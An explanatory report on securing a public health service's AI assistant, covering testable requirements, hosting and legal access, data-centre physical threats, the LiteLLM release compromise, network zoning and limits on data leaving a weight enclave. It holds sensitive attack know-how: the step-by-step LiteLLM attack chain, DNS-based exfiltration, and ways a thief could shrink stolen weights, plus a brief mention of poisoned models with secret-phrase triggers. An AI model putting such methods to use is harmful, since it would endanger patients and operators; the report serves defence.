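Most of these documents rest on a few principles. An auditor cannot test a principle directly, so each principle needs at least one requirement that a system can pass or fail. The health service chose the numbers below itself.

| Principle | Testable requirement | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Least privilege: give each person or program only the access its work needs | An account loses any permission that it has not used for 90 days | A current export of permissions, with the date of last use |
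| Separation: keep users and systems with different needs apart | No university project can connect to a machine that holds patient data | The log of a quarterly attempt to connect from a project account |
| Assumed breach: plan for an intruder who is already inside | Staff detect and block a tester who starts with a working account within 30 minutes | The tester's report, compared with the times of the alerts |
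| Data minimisation: collect little and delete it early | No prompt remains in a log or its backup for more than 30 days | The oldest entry in every store, found by a search in the auditor's presence |
| Verified origin: know where data and software came from | The service refuses to load a model file whose digital signature does not match | The record of a test with one altered byte |
| Human approval of grave actions | Two named officials approve every new model before clinicians can use it | Approvals matched one by one with the list of models installed |
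| Recoverability: be able to return to a clean state | Staff restore the records and the last trusted model within eight hours | The timed log of the latest full rehearsal |
| Accountability: connect every action with a person | Staff can name the person responsible for any logged action, including an agent's, within one hour | Answers for 20 entries that the auditor picks at random |

A digital signature is a code, made with a secret key, that no longer matches the file if anyone alters it. Assumed breach is the principle behind zero trust, in which the system verifies every request. Several of the other principles also appear in the ten data security steps that US and allied agencies issued in May 2025.

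Very little of this evidence consists of policy documents. If a rule requires prompts to be deleted after 30 days, an auditor can check the age of the oldest log entry to see whether the deletion works, which the written rule alone can't show. The auditor can also check the log's size. If 4 gigabytes of prompts are added each day, the log should level off at 120 gigabytes, so a terabyte would show that something is wrong.

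Guo and Tomlinson warn that traditional audits examine a system at a single moment, while AI systems change constantly through new data and updated models. They recommend automated logging wherever software touches the data. For the health service, this means running the quick tests every day and keeping the results, so that the annual auditor can review a full year of them instead of only that day's. Tests that take more work, such as a full restoration, can stay quarterly or yearly.

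### Rewriting "data shall be secure"

Suppose the health service's draft contract says "data shall be secure". The supplier can sign it without doing anything, and after a breach the two sides would argue about what the clause meant. To fix the clause, the health service has to pick one kind of data and one way it could be lost.

It starts with a thief who has a clinician's password and uses it to copy patient records in bulk. Suppose that past logs show only one clinician in 1,000 opening the records of more than 200 patients in a day. The sentence can then become:

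> The director of clinical records shall ensure that no clinician's account, including any AI agent acting for it, can open the records of more than 200 patients in 24 hours without a second person's approval. Every three months, an independent tester shall try to open 1,000 records from a test account. The system passes if it refuses to open the 201st and alerts the duty officer within five minutes. It shall first pass by 31 March 2027. If it fails a test, the director has 14 days to repair the fault and repeat the test.

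This version has an owner, a threshold, a test and a deadline. The owner is one person, because members of a committee can blame each other. The threshold is a number of patients rather than requests, since a single request to an AI agent might open hundreds of records. It also covers agents explicitly, because otherwise a thief could ask an agent to copy the records.

The limit of 200 patients a day can be checked with arithmetic. One stolen account would need 150,000 days, or about 411 years, to copy all 30 million records, and a hundred stolen accounts would still need about four years. About 20 of the 20,000 clinicians would have to ask for approval each day, which a small team can handle. If the limit were 40, many ordinary clinicians would reach it every day, and the people approving their requests would soon stop reading them.

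Even a good requirement covers only part of the original sentence. This one does not stop a curious doctor from opening a minister's single record, or an administrator from copying the database file without opening records one at a time. Each of those cases needs its own requirement. Spelling out what "Data shall be secure" leaves out may take 20 or 30 paragraphs.

### Binding and voluntary rules

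The health service can impose such requirements on its own suppliers, but people disagree about whether governments should impose them on the whole AI industry. In *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025) studied seven American security regimes in fields such as nuclear power, chemicals and health care. They found that a regime needs a capable body in charge, clear requirements, a way to verify compliance, and penalties or rewards. Where one of these was weak, fewer organisations complied and security gaps were more common.

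They then compared four options for AI. A law with government inspectors could set the highest standard and cover every developer of high-risk models, but it would cost the industry most. Making security a condition of selling to the government would be less burdensome, but it would not cover companies that do not want government contracts. Certification by an industry body would draw on engineers' knowledge of what works, but the body might lower its standards to keep members from leaving. Pure self-regulation would impose no burden and probably produce very uneven results. These ratings are informed judgements, since nobody has yet run the four schemes side by side.

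Opponents of binding rules worry about cost, small firms and foreign competition. The current US government largely shares this view. The White House's June 2026 executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, rejects "overly burdensome regulation" but acknowledges that advanced AI raises new security concerns. Lee reports that Singaporean members of parliament asked whether the new licences would send investment to neighbouring countries. The minister replied that a clear framework gives businesses certainty and that the government can adjust the detailed requirements later.

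In October the British government proposed an amendment to its cyber bill that would help it find out how AI security incidents happen and prevent repeats, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. But Smith (2026) warns in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the clause would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their products. Both descriptions can be true, because investigators need access to find the cause of an incident. The disagreement is about who should limit that access.

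The case for binding rules is much stronger for infrastructure that a state buys than for the industry at large. Mitch and colleagues object to purchasing conditions mainly because companies can choose not to sell to the state, but a company that does so will not hold the patient records. The public also cannot switch to another national health service if this one is careless. The requirements should bind the supplier to results, such as the limit of 200 patients, and leave the method open, because methods will change several times during a long contract. This approach works less well for chips and network equipment, where a handful of makers can refuse a single country's terms, so several governments would probably have to demand the same terms together.

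### Whether to designate AI as critical infrastructure

AI is not among the 16 sectors that the United States recognises as critical infrastructure. In August 2026 the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation called for a new sector that would include frontier models, their weights, AI data centres and chips. *The push to designate AI as the next critical infrastructure sector* (Johnson, 2026) reports the group's argument that one attack could spread across several sectors because many public and private services now depend on a handful of models. The group wants the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) to take the lead because it already manages eight sectors and is used to working across departments.

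Designation would bring help, often free, including threat intelligence, security software and assistance after an attack. It also affects which industries federal agencies put first when resources are short. The AI industry therefore has a reason to want it, but caution is warranted because priority means less as more industries receive it. Advocates of space and cloud computing have made similar cases for their own industries.

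Matt Hayden, a former Homeland Security official, told Johnson that he expects frontier models to gain the status eventually, perhaps through an existing sector such as information technology. He also predicted a bureaucratic fight over who would be in charge. The argument for a separate sector therefore depends on whether AI needs specialists and plans that the existing sectors cannot supply. The gap analysis partly supports this, at least for training clusters. It is less clear that chip factories, data centres and model developers have enough in common to share one plan.

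Designating a sector as critical infrastructure can also bring less protection than the label implies. Britain designated its data centres as critical national infrastructure over two years ago, but their operators are still waiting for the detailed duties. American hospitals already belong to a designated sector, so adding one for AI would do little to protect their patient records. It would do more for the company that supplies their AI model, because that company could receive warnings about attackers before they reached its customers.

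## Choosing the site, the operator and the suppliers

The health service must next decide who will run its assistant and where. The choice determines which courts can demand the data and who can stop the service, and it is hard to reverse once both sides have signed a contract.

### Four arrangements compared

The options differ mainly in which governments have power over the operator and in who controls the encryption keys, the secret codes that unscramble data.

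| Arrangement | Who holds the keys | Whose courts can demand the data | Who can switch it off | Who patches it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State-run centre | The health service | The country's own | The state, though foreign makers can stop selling it parts and updates | State employees |
| Domestic company | The company, unless the contract says otherwise | The country's own, and possibly those of countries where the company or its parent does business | The company or a new owner | The company |
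| Foreign cloud with servers in the country | The provider by default; the health service can keep the keys to stored data | The country's own and the provider's home courts | The provider, or its government through sanctions | The provider |
| Mixed design | The health service, for everything about patients | The country's own for patient data; both for the cloud part | The state for the patient part; the provider for the rest | Each operator patches its own part |

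In the mixed design, a state-run centre holds the records, search index and logs, and runs an open model on its own chips. Guo and Tomlinson note that running an open model locally can improve privacy and security. A foreign cloud handles work that doesn't involve patients, such as questions about published guidelines, and stores an encrypted backup.

Holding the encryption keys protects stored data better than it protects an AI service. A cloud company cannot read an encrypted backup without the key. But a model needs readable text, so the health service would have to release the key to the machines that run the model, and whoever administers those machines might be able to read the prompts. Confidential computing, which processes data inside a hardware-protected area, reduces this risk but does not remove it. If a bidder offers "customer-held keys", the health service should ask whether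 the offer covers data while it is being processed.

### Foreign legal demands

Bradshaw (2026), in *Compelled Access Does Not Care Where Your Data Lives*, separates three questions that buyers often merge: where the data is stored, who can read it, and whom a government can order to produce it. The answer to the third depends on which company holds the data, not where it is stored. The US CLOUD Act of 2018 lets American authorities demand data from American technology companies wherever they store it (The News International, *US CLOUD Act sparks global concerns*, 2026). A US provider can therefore be ordered to hand over the health service's records even if it keeps them in the country's own capital.

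The Act's reach is limited. It is part of criminal procedure, so investigators normally need a judge's warrant for the content of stored files, and it does not oblige a company to decrypt data for which it has no key. An order for one suspect's medical file seems much more likely than an order for all 30 million. However, separate laws cover intelligence agencies, and patients may never find out that a foreign state has read their records.

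Governments are now arguing about who may sell cloud services to the state. On 3 June 2026, the European Commission proposed a Cloud and AI Development Act with a four-tier scale of sovereignty. Tech Times' *EU Tech Sovereignty Laws Target Amazon, Microsoft, Google Cloud* (2026) argues that US companies cannot meet the proposal's standards while the CLOUD Act binds them. In November the US secretary of state, Marco Rubio, reportedly told diplomats to defend the CLOUD Act. *Marco Rubio Tells Diplomats to Push for US Cloud Firms' Access* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that he warned that a draft EU law and France's cloud certification could keep US companies out of some government contracts.

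A European buyer does not have to wait for the outcome to find out who can demand the data. Bradshaw points out that since September 2025 EU law has required every provider serving the Union to publish part of this information for each service. The health service can request the rest in writing, including the names of parent companies and of subcontractors whose staff can access the machines.

### Whether domestic hosting is safer

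Using a state-run centre, or a domestic company with no foreign parent and little foreign business, avoids most foreign legal demands for patient records. Either choice also removes the danger that a foreign government orders its provider to suspend the service. Such an order is unlikely between allies, but the health service could not rebuild its assistant in a week if it happened. The patients' own government can still demand their records, and may find it easier to get them if it runs the centre.

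Viggh and Tsagaratos (2026) go further in *Securing Intelligence*, a report from MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, and recommend running AI systems on isolated networks for defence, research laboratories and critical infrastructure. They argue that cloud providers can see everything their clients ask, and cite the leak of Samsung's source code through ChatGPT. Samsung's staff had pasted the code into a public chatbot, which a government contract would not involve, so the case is only loosely comparable. Complete isolation would also be impractical for an assistant that 20,000 clinicians use in hospitals around the country.

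Domestic hosting does not prevent careless set-up. Many organisations run their own AI gateway using LiteLLM, a free program. *Off Guard* (Shriki, 2026) reports that the security company Wiz scanned about 3,000 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet and found that nearly one in ten accepted a default master key or required no login. Some of these may have been test machines with nothing valuable on them. State ownership does not guarantee security either. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank IAPS that draws on 21 experts, notes that foreign actors frequently breach even high-security government systems. Insiders remain a risk under any owner.

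Owning data centres does not end dependence on imported hardware either. Russia's two leading AI developers, Yandex and the state-controlled Sberbank, own theirs, but their supercomputers run on Nvidia A100 chips, a model from 2020. Sanctions make newer chips and replacements hard to buy, according to KSL's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data center in attack on AI ambitions*, a Reuters report. Sberbank's deputy chief executive called Nvidia's control of the standard software for AI chips an even greater problem.

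Large foreign providers have an advantage in staff. A week has 168 hours, so keeping one security analyst on watch day and night takes about five people. Keeping four on watch takes about 20, not counting the staff who patch machines. A global cloud company spreads this cost over thousands of customers and can repair a flaw across all its centres at once. It can also store a country's data abroad, out of reach of a war at home. Ukraine changed its law in February 2022, days before the Russian invasion, so that public bodies could move their data to clouds abroad.

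Domestic hosting is therefore safer against foreign legal powers, but it may be less safe against hackers unless the state pays for enough skilled people. The health service chooses the mixed design, which keeps patient data out of foreign hands, gives the state's security team a smaller system to defend, and leaves an encrypted copy abroad.

The weak point is the sorting of requests. If 700,000 of the million daily requests concern patients and the sorting program misroutes one in 1,000 of them, it would send 700 requests about patients abroad every day. Clinicians should instead look up guidelines on a separate page that has no connection to patient records and blocks anything resembling a patient number. The health service should also disconnect the foreign cloud for one working day a year to check that the system handling patient requests works without it.

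### Physical attacks in 2026

Iranian drones hit Amazon's data centres in the Gulf in March, causing temporary outages, and Iran warned that other US technology companies could be next, according to Bloomberg Government's *Data Centers Confront Rising Cyber and Physical Security Threats* (2026).

On 8 October a reported Ukrainian drone strike shut down a Yandex data centre in Sasovo, Russia, one of the company's five. Antoniuk (2026) reports in *Major Yandex data center in Russia hit by Ukrainian drone strike* that connectivity on Yandex's network fell to about 70% of normal. The company moved work to its other sites, but warned that customers might not be able to add capacity. A day later drones knocked out several modules of the Yandex centre in Kaluga, which the company had called its most powerful, according to The Insider's *Drones attack two Yandex data centers in two days* (2026).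 The two sites are more than 300 kilometres apart.

On 14 October drones struck Sberbank's centre in Balakovo, the largest in the country. KSL reports that Sberbank's services continued normally, and that some commentators credited better protection. It is hard to judge whether they are right, because the Yandex centres that drones hit had housed all three of Yandex's working supercomputers, while the one planned for Balakovo was not due to start until 2027. Neither company has said what equipment it lost, which makes the comparison harder still.

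A fence will not stop a drone. A civilian operator can do very little against a military strike, but it can keep a second site ready. This is easier for the health service than for Yandex, because the service's model and patient database together fill little more than a terabyte. The chips are the expensive part, but a second site with half the capacity could serve emergency wards first and let other requests wait. The encrypted backup abroad is for the case where an attacker hits both sites.

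### Requirements for the building

Owners have largely set the physical rules for data centres themselves, according to Bloomberg Government. The most detailed model for a high-security site is ICD 705, the US intelligence community's directive on rooms for its most sensitive information. It is compulsory for an American facility that handles such information. The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues applies parts of it to AI centres:

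- Walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, normally without windows, and pipes and cables must not leave gaps in it.
- Guards respond to an alarm within 5 minutes where secret material lies in the open, or 15 minutes where staff have locked it in approved containers.
- Metal shielding blocks radio signals, filters stop anyone from reading activity off the power line, and staff may not use wireless devices.
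- Cables that carry traffic from the most sensitive machines out of the secured zone run through hardened pipes with alarms.

The health service is aiming for SL4 and does not handle intelligence, so it can choose among these measures. It makes sense to copy the five-minute response, because data on a running server is more exposed than papers in a locked cabinet. IAPS warns that attackers can infer encryption keys from a machine's electromagnetic signals or power use, and that today's AI hardware is probably poorly defended against this. Shielding the whole building would be expensive, but the health service can put the machines that store its keys in one small shielded room and use distance to protect the rest. In open air, a radio signal is about a hundred times weaker at 100 metres than at 10 metres.

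Cooling, fire suppression and door locks also run on computers, usually simpler ones than the servers. A former White House cyber official told Bloomberg Government that people overlook these systems, although an attacker who controlled them could shut down everything else. Frequent repairs give attackers another way in. Guo and Tomlinson write that hardware fails daily in the largest AI centres, and sometimes hourly, so technicians and spare parts are constantly entering the building.

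| Part of the site | Requirement | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Perimeter | Guards reach any alarm within five minutes | Unannounced alarms, timed |
| Entrance | Interlocking doors admit one person at a time, with a card and a fingerprint | A tester tries to follow an employee in |
| Repairs | Staff escort every outside technician and destroy failed disks on site | The auditor matches repairs with visitor and destruction records |
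| Power | The centre can run for 48 hours without the grid | A yearly run on generators at full load |
| Cooling, fire and door systems | Nobody can reach them from the internet or the office network | A tester tries from both |
| Key room | No usable signal escapes | Specialists measure it before opening and after any building work |
| Second site | It takes over emergency requests within one hour | A switchover twice a year, on a working day |

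A centre of this size can meet the power requirement. If 300 GPUs and their cooling draw 600 kilowatts, running them for 48 hours takes 28,800 kilowatt-hours, or roughly 8,600 litres of diesel. Operators are most likely to neglect the switchover test, since companies have had few real chances to practise, according to Bloomberg Government.

### How attackers hijacked an AI gateway

An intruder does not need to enter the building if its staff install his software for him. On 21 October 2026 LiteLLM's official release system published a version, 1.107.0, that stole passwords and keys. Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces how this happened:

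1. On 27 May somebody at the company put a file containing a master key in a public code repository. Colleagues soon noticed and removed the file, but nobody cancelled the key.
2. On 10 October the attacker used it to enter an experimental system for AI agents. There he found an access token that belonged to the owner of all the company's code, with no limits on what it could do.
3. He used the token to collect more credentials, including those of two engineers.
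4. He tried to get a change to the release system approved and failed. He then used the owner's token to switch off the protection.
5. A release normally needed approval from an account tied to a device in the office. The company had relaxed this rule that week, so that any two engineers could publish. The attacker started the release as one engineer and approved it as another.

The bad version appeared at about 11:40 UTC. The company noticed shortly before 13:00, blocked the package at 13:23 and removed the last ready-made copies at 14:20. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* that the release system had also signed the bad version, and that the label "latest" pointed to infected copies. The malicious code started whenever any Python program ran on the machine, and stole cloud credentials, browser passwords and the gateway's own keys to AI services.

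*Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026) cites a Wiz estimate that the package was downloaded about 49,000 times. The number of victims is probably much lower, because automated systems download the same package repeatedly. No organisation has publicly confirmed a breach, but within about four and a half hours of the release the thieves were testing stolen Amazon logins to see which AI models they could use.

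Attackers had already compromised LiteLLM in March. The problem also affects large companies. In November attackers hijacked the official package of Microsoft's Agent Framework, which is used to build AI agents, and published two malicious versions in about half an hour (Fadilpašić, 2026, *Microsoft's official Agent Framework Python package on PyPI hijacked*).

### Checking what suppliers deliver

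The malicious LiteLLM release carried a valid signature, so checking signatures is not enough. The health service needs several checks in sequence:

1. Before buying, rank each product by the damage it could do, and require suppliers to impose the same security terms on their own suppliers.
2. Obtain an origin record that shows who made the product and who has handled it since.
3. On arrival, verify the signature, serial number or fingerprint. A fingerprint is a short code calculated from a file, which changes if anyone alters the file.
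4. Save a component list, so that staff can find every affected machine when news of a flaw breaks.
5. Test the product in isolation, then install it on a few machines before the rest, and keep the previous version.

| Product | Origin record | Check on arrival | Component list | Staged test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI chips and servers | Maker, distributor and each carrier | Serial numbers that the maker sent separately; seals; a comparison with reference photographs | Boards, controllers and their built-in software | A week of work on invented data |
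| Network equipment | The same | The same, plus signatures on built-in software | The same | Monitoring for connections that nobody configured |
| Software packages | Publisher, source code and release system | Signature, and the fingerprint of the exact version | Every other package it uses | A machine with decoy passwords and no internet access |
| Downloaded models | Publisher, original model and later training | Fingerprint of every file | File formats, and any code supplied with the weights | A fixed set of medical questions, run on an isolated machine |

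Inspecting only a sample of the hardware gives little protection against a targeted attack. At eight GPUs per server, the health service's 300 GPUs need 38 servers. If an attacker has altered one server, inspectors who open ten have a 26% chance of opening the altered one. The health service could feasibly open all 38. India's 38,231 GPUs would fill about 4,800 servers, and opening ten would give a 0.2% chance. A large buyer can make targeting harder by ordering from general stock without naming the final user. Cables, cooling and power equipment also need checks because, according to IAPS, attackers can alter them before installation. IAPS considers components made in China especially risky but does not assume that others are safe.

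An inspection of this kind would not find a weakness that the designer built into a chip. Buying from different makers limits the damage in some places. For the lines between sites, Thiergart and colleagues require two encryption devices in series from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one does not expose the traffic. AI chips have no similar solution, because few companies make them and software written for one maker's chips often needs changes to run on another's.

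The simplest defence against malicious software packages is to wait before installing new releases. The bad LiteLLM version was available for less than two hours, so a rule against installing anything less than seven days old would have kept it out. Staff should also specify the exact version and fingerprint they want, never "latest". Waiting leaves known flaws unrepaired for longer, and attackers now exploit them sooner. The health service therefore allows an exception when a release repairs a flaw that attackers are already using. Two engineers then read the changes, and the package goes through the isolated test within 24 hours. In that test, the LiteLLM code would have tried to send the decoy passwords to the attacker's server, and the blocked connection would have raised an alarm.

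Some older file formats can contain commands that run as soon as a program opens the file, so the health service accepts downloaded models only in formats that hold nothing but numbers and labels. Calculating the fingerprint of the 1-terabyte model takes about 17 minutes at a gigabyte per second, which is quick enough to repeat every time staff install a copy. A matching fingerprint shows that the health service has the file the publisher released, but not whether someone poisoned the model's training data before that. A fixed set of test questions may also miss a behaviour that only a secret phrase triggers.

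## Dividing the network and limiting what can leave it

Eventually, a tampered product will get past delivery checks, and a clinician will lose a password. The network's layout then determines which machines an intruder can reach and how quickly data can leave.

If the health service has 100 machines on an undivided network, an intruder who controls one of them can try to connect to the other 99. Segmentation means sorting the machines into groups and blocking every connection between groups unless someone has specifically allowed it. An attacker can still break into the first machine but can do much less with it.

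### One request through four zones

Guo and Tomlinson describe four zones, which are a practical way to form the groups. The access zone faces outwards and contains the AI gateway. The computing zone contains the AI chips, and the data storage zone holds the records, search index and model files. The management zone contains the systems that configure, update and monitor the other three.

Suppose a doctor asks the assistant whether a patient can take penicillin. The health service has set a check at each boundary that her question crosses:

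1. Ward to access zone: her computer sends the question over a private line to the gateway, the only machine that hospitals can reach. The gateway checks her login and her computer's certificate, and refuses any account that sends more than 20 questions in a minute.
2. Access to computing: the gateway passes the question to a program that will assemble the prompt. A firewall, which blocks all but permitted connections, accepts traffic only from the gateway and only in one format.
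3. Computing to data storage: the program requests the patient's allergies and recent letters. The storage zone checks that this doctor may see this patient, and releases nothing about anyone else.
4. Computing to access: the model's answer returns to the gateway, which checks its length and searches it for other patients' numbers.
5. Access zone to ward: the gateway sends the answer to the computer that asked, and to no other address.

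The management zone receives a copy of the logs, but it is not on this route, and nothing the doctor sends can open a connection to it.

An AI agent may call the model dozens of times to answer one question, and those calls can start inside the computing zone, where the gateway does not check them. Guo and Tomlinson note that a gateway may also run inside this zone to check such calls, and that operators should monitor it as closely as the first. The health service installs a second gateway there.

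With four zones, there are 12 directions in which one zone could try to connect to another. The health service writes down what each may carry:

| From | To access | To computing | To data storage | To management |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | – | Questions | New records, through one transfer machine | Logs only |
| Computing | Nothing, except answers to the gateway's questions | – | Requests for one patient's records | Logs only |
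| Data storage | Encrypted backups, through the transfer machine | Nothing, except replies to requests | – | Logs only |
| Management | Settings and updates | Settings and updates | Settings and updates | – |

Every three months a tester connects a laptop to each zone and tries to make connections in all 12 directions. Any connection that succeeds but isn't listed in the table is a failure, even if it is harmless. The test should include DNS, the system that looks up internet addresses, because firewalls often let these lookups through and attackers can hide stolen data in them a few characters at a time.

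### Why inspection fails inside a training cluster

On an office network, an inspection device sits between groups of machines and searches the traffic for known malicious code or sensitive data, such as a column of patient numbers. Such a device is hard to place in a training cluster. Guo and Tomlinson describe direct links between chips in the same rack, which carry traffic that bypasses the ordinary network.

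Even if there were a place to inspect the traffic, its volume would be a problem. The health service's 300 GPUs, each sending 400 gigabits a second, could together produce 120,000 gigabits a second. If one device could inspect 100 gigabits a second, the centre would need 1,200 devices, or four for every GPU.

Inspecting traffic inside the cluster can also slow training. The corrections that chips exchange during training travel in short, intense bursts, as Guo and Tomlinson explain, and a small delay anywhere holds up the whole cluster. If a one-second training step contains 1,000 exchanges in sequence and inspection adds 50 microseconds to each, the step takes 5% longer, and a 60-day training run would take 63 days.

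The hardest problem is that the traffic consists of long runs of numbers, so weights being stolen look the same as weights being sent to the next chip. Faster devices would not solve this. The problem also arises, on a smaller scale, when running a finished model, because a 1-terabyte model does not fit in one chip's memory and several chips have to exchange data for every word fragment.

Operators can still watch which machines communicate without reading what they send. The scheduling software lists the machines that belong to each job, so a connection between a university project and the assistant is suspicious whatever it carries. Guo and Tomlinson recommend monitoring such patterns. This would miss a thief who connects only to machines in his own job, so the most important check has to be at the edge of the cluster. About 12 short answers a second leave the cluster there, few enough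 to examine one by one.

### The management network

All these boundaries depend on the management network, because administrators use it to set the firewalls' rules. An intruder who controls the management network can switch off the gateway's checks, copy any disk or load a different model, while one who controls only the gateway can read the questions that pass through it.

Part of this network connects to a small controller on each server's main circuit board, called a baseboard management controller, which operates below the operating system. It works even when the server has crashed, and it can change how the server starts. Guo and Tomlinson list weaknesses that researchers have found in these controllers, including leaked credentials, insecure interfaces that allow full remote access, and ways for an attacker to move from the controller into the server.

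Malicious code planted in a controller's built-in software can survive a new operating system and even a new disk, so wiping the machine, the usual remedy, may not remove it. Each of the health service's 38 AI servers has one of these controllers. If they share a password, anyone who obtains it can get into all of them.

### The Cloud One breach

Hackers reached the management network of the US Air Force's Cloud One in 2026. The system, started in 2017, uses services from Microsoft, Amazon, Oracle and Google. Scores of applications run on it, including some for pay, personnel and maintenance. One combines air defence radar data from across North America, and another tracks bombs and missiles at more than 200 locations.

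*Hackers breach US Air Force flagship Cloud One computing platform* (2026), a Reuters report of 27 November in The Straits Times, cites three people who said hackers had broken into the platform. One source said the hackers exploited a software flaw to reach the control plane, or management network, which the source compared to a universal remote. In theory, the hackers could have used it to check the status of military aircraft or track spare parts, but it is unclear whether they did.

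Staff found the intrusion while upgrading the system, about a month or less before the report. Because of the discovery, the Air Force stopped moving back-office applications to Cloud One for a time, and some users lost their administrator rights. Personnel also could not update applications already on the platform, just as the technology industry was disclosing a new batch of serious flaws. Investigators called in Cyber Command, the US military's cyber force, to assess the damage.

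A day later, ABC News' *Hackers got into the Air Force cloud computing system* (2026), an Associated Press report, gave a milder account based on one unnamed person, who called the breach a minor nuisance. The person said that the hackers had got in early in 2026, that no mission-critical or classified systems were affected, and that the military had since dealt with the threat. The White House's security councils were still investigating.

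Both accounts could be true if the intruders reached powerful controls and did little with them. But Reuters could not establish the full scope of the breach, which anyone calling it minor would need to know. It also could not find out who the hackers were, which flaw they used or whether they stole data. The Air Force declined to discuss the details. If both reports have the dates right, the intruders may have had access for more than six months before anyone noticed.

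In 2023, Cloud One's leaders publicly claimed a "100% success rate" against attempted break-ins. Bernstein (2026), in *US Air Force cloud breach underscores risks*, reports that experts consider zero trust, under which every request needs authorisation, a goal that keeps changing and is never fully reached.

Cloud One is a general cloud platform, but an AI centre has the same kind of control plane. The breach suggests that staff should check the management network on a schedule, since they may not happen to be upgrading it when an intruder arrives. It also suggests that they need another way to install urgent repairs if they can no longer trust that network. The health service adds both to its list:

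| Requirement | Test |
|---|---|
| Controllers have their own cables and switches, with no route from other zones, hospitals or the internet | A tester tries to reach them from each |
| No controller can connect to another | From one controller's cable, the tester tries the other 37 |
| Every controller has a different password | The auditor runs a program that looks for duplicates |
| Administrators enter through one workstation, which records what they do | Staff replay a session that the auditor picks at random |
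| Every night, a program compares all settings and built-in software with an approved copy | The tester changes one setting, and an alarm must follow by morning |
| Staff can install an urgent repair with the management network switched off | A rehearsal on two servers each year |

The repair test is slow and unpopular because someone has to carry a disk to each machine. At 20 minutes per server, two technicians would need just over six hours for all 38. They would need about 800 hours for a centre with India's roughly 4,800 servers, so a large centre should instead build a second management network that is normally disconnected.

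### Weight enclaves

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues describes a network with no outside connection, subdivided to include weight enclaves. These are small networks for systems that need direct access to the most valuable models, including the machines that train a model, run it or study its internal workings.

Only approved code with a valid digital signature can run in an enclave, and engineers may not write and try out programs there. Everyone else works in the wider isolated network and sends requests to the enclave. Experiments that an AI model designs also run outside the enclave, in confined environments with few permissions.

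Each enclave has to fit inside one building, and no network may connect two enclaves directly. The wider isolated network can span several sites. For the lines between sites, Thiergart and colleagues require the two encryption devices to come from different suppliers, following a US National Security Agency principle called the "Rule of Two". The devices must also have a US government security validation at level 3 out of 4. A government buyer may be able to get devices that the agency itself has certified to a higher standard than private companies can normally use.

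In their draft, Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether any long-distance line can withstand attacks by the most capable states, even with several encryption devices in a row.

The enclave's last defence is a limit on how fast data can leave. Hardware enforces the limit, so neither malicious software nor a bribed administrator can raise it with a command. A simple version would be a deliberately slow cable link. Unlike alarms and inspection, the limit works even if nobody notices the theft. Anything too large for the link has to travel on an encrypted disk, under guard.

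Thiergart and colleagues set no figure for the limit and leave each organisation to choose one based on its model and the attackers it faces. They suggest several ways to keep legitimate traffic small, such as removing a model's working notes from its answers before sending them out, or sending summaries of results instead of raw data. The method relies on the weights being much larger than anything that has to leave the network.

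### How much time a limit buys

The time needed to copy a file out of the network is its size divided by the speed of the link. A byte is 8 bits, so the health service's 1-terabyte model is 8 trillion bits. Copying it out takes about 13 minutes at 10 gigabits a second and about 93 days at 1 megabit a second.

| What leaves | Size | At 10 gigabits a second | At 1 megabit a second |
|---|---|---|---|
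| The model | 1 terabyte | 13 minutes | 93 days |
| A month of prompts and answers | 120 gigabytes | 96 seconds | 11 days |
| All 30 million patient records | 60 gigabytes | 48 seconds | 5.6 days |
| One patient's record | 2 kilobytes | Less than 2 microseconds | 16 milliseconds |

The assistant could work within the slower limit. If an answer averages 2 kilobytes, a million answers a day need about 185 kilobits a second. A busy morning with five times the average load would need about 930 kilobits a second, which only just fits. X-rays and scans would not fit, so clinicians would have to open those through the hospitals' existing image system.

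A cap on outbound data protects model weights far better than patient records, because a hundredth of a model is useless to a thief, while a hundredth of the patient database contains 300,000 people's medical histories. A thief who wants only one minister's file can copy it out in 16 milliseconds. Any network limit that lets the assistant answer a question would also let that file through.

A daily cap on outgoing data helps a little. The assistant normally sends out about 2 gigabytes a day, while a link of 1 megabit a second could carry almost 11. If the link shuts down after 3 gigabytes, a thief who hides stolen data among ordinary answers can take about 1 gigabyte a day. At that rate, copying the model would take about 1,000 days, but the thief could still take 500,000 patient records every day. The limit of 200 patients per account protects the records much better, because it applies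 before the data reaches the link.

The 93-day estimate for stealing the model is also optimistic. A thief could round each weight from 16 bits to 4, which usually lowers the model's quality somewhat, and finish in 23 days. The health service started from an open model, so a thief needs only what the service added. Engineers often store such additions in a small separate file. If that file is 1% of the model's size, or 10 gigabytes, a thief could send it out in 22 hours. The assumption behind the SL5 limit therefore holds for a laboratory that trains its own frontier model, but not for many public services.

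Any limit on outgoing data also has to account for how long intruders could go unnoticed. If they had six months, as they may have had at Cloud One, they could copy the full model almost twice over a link of 1 megabit a second. To make one copy take a year, the health service would have to cut the link to about 250 kilobits a second, and answers would pile up every busy morning. It is better to detect intruders sooner. If the health service can reliably do so within 30 days, they could copy only a third of the model over the 1-megabit link.

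The sum holds only if there is one way out, but a real centre has several, including the line to its encrypted backup abroad. A full copy at 1 megabit a second would take 5.6 days and be out of date before it finished. If 200,000 records change each day, however, the changes come to 400 megabytes and can leave in under an hour. The health service therefore sends the first full copy on an encrypted disk and only the daily changes over the line, which has its own limit. Incoming data needs no such limit, so staff can still restore a backup at full speed.

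### One-way links

A data diode is a link that can carry data in only one direction. A common type is an optical fibre with a light source at one end and a sensor at the other, so no password or change of settings can reverse it. The health service sends its logs through diodes, so an intruder in the computing zone may be able to add false entries but cannot use the link to delete the true ones.

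RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (August 2026) proposes a whole centre built on this principle. The centre would run only finished models and aim for SL5. The design divides it into strictly separated parts, connects them with diodes, and gives each component only the features it needs. Engineers would use mathematical proofs to check the most critical components and the rules for passing data between parts.

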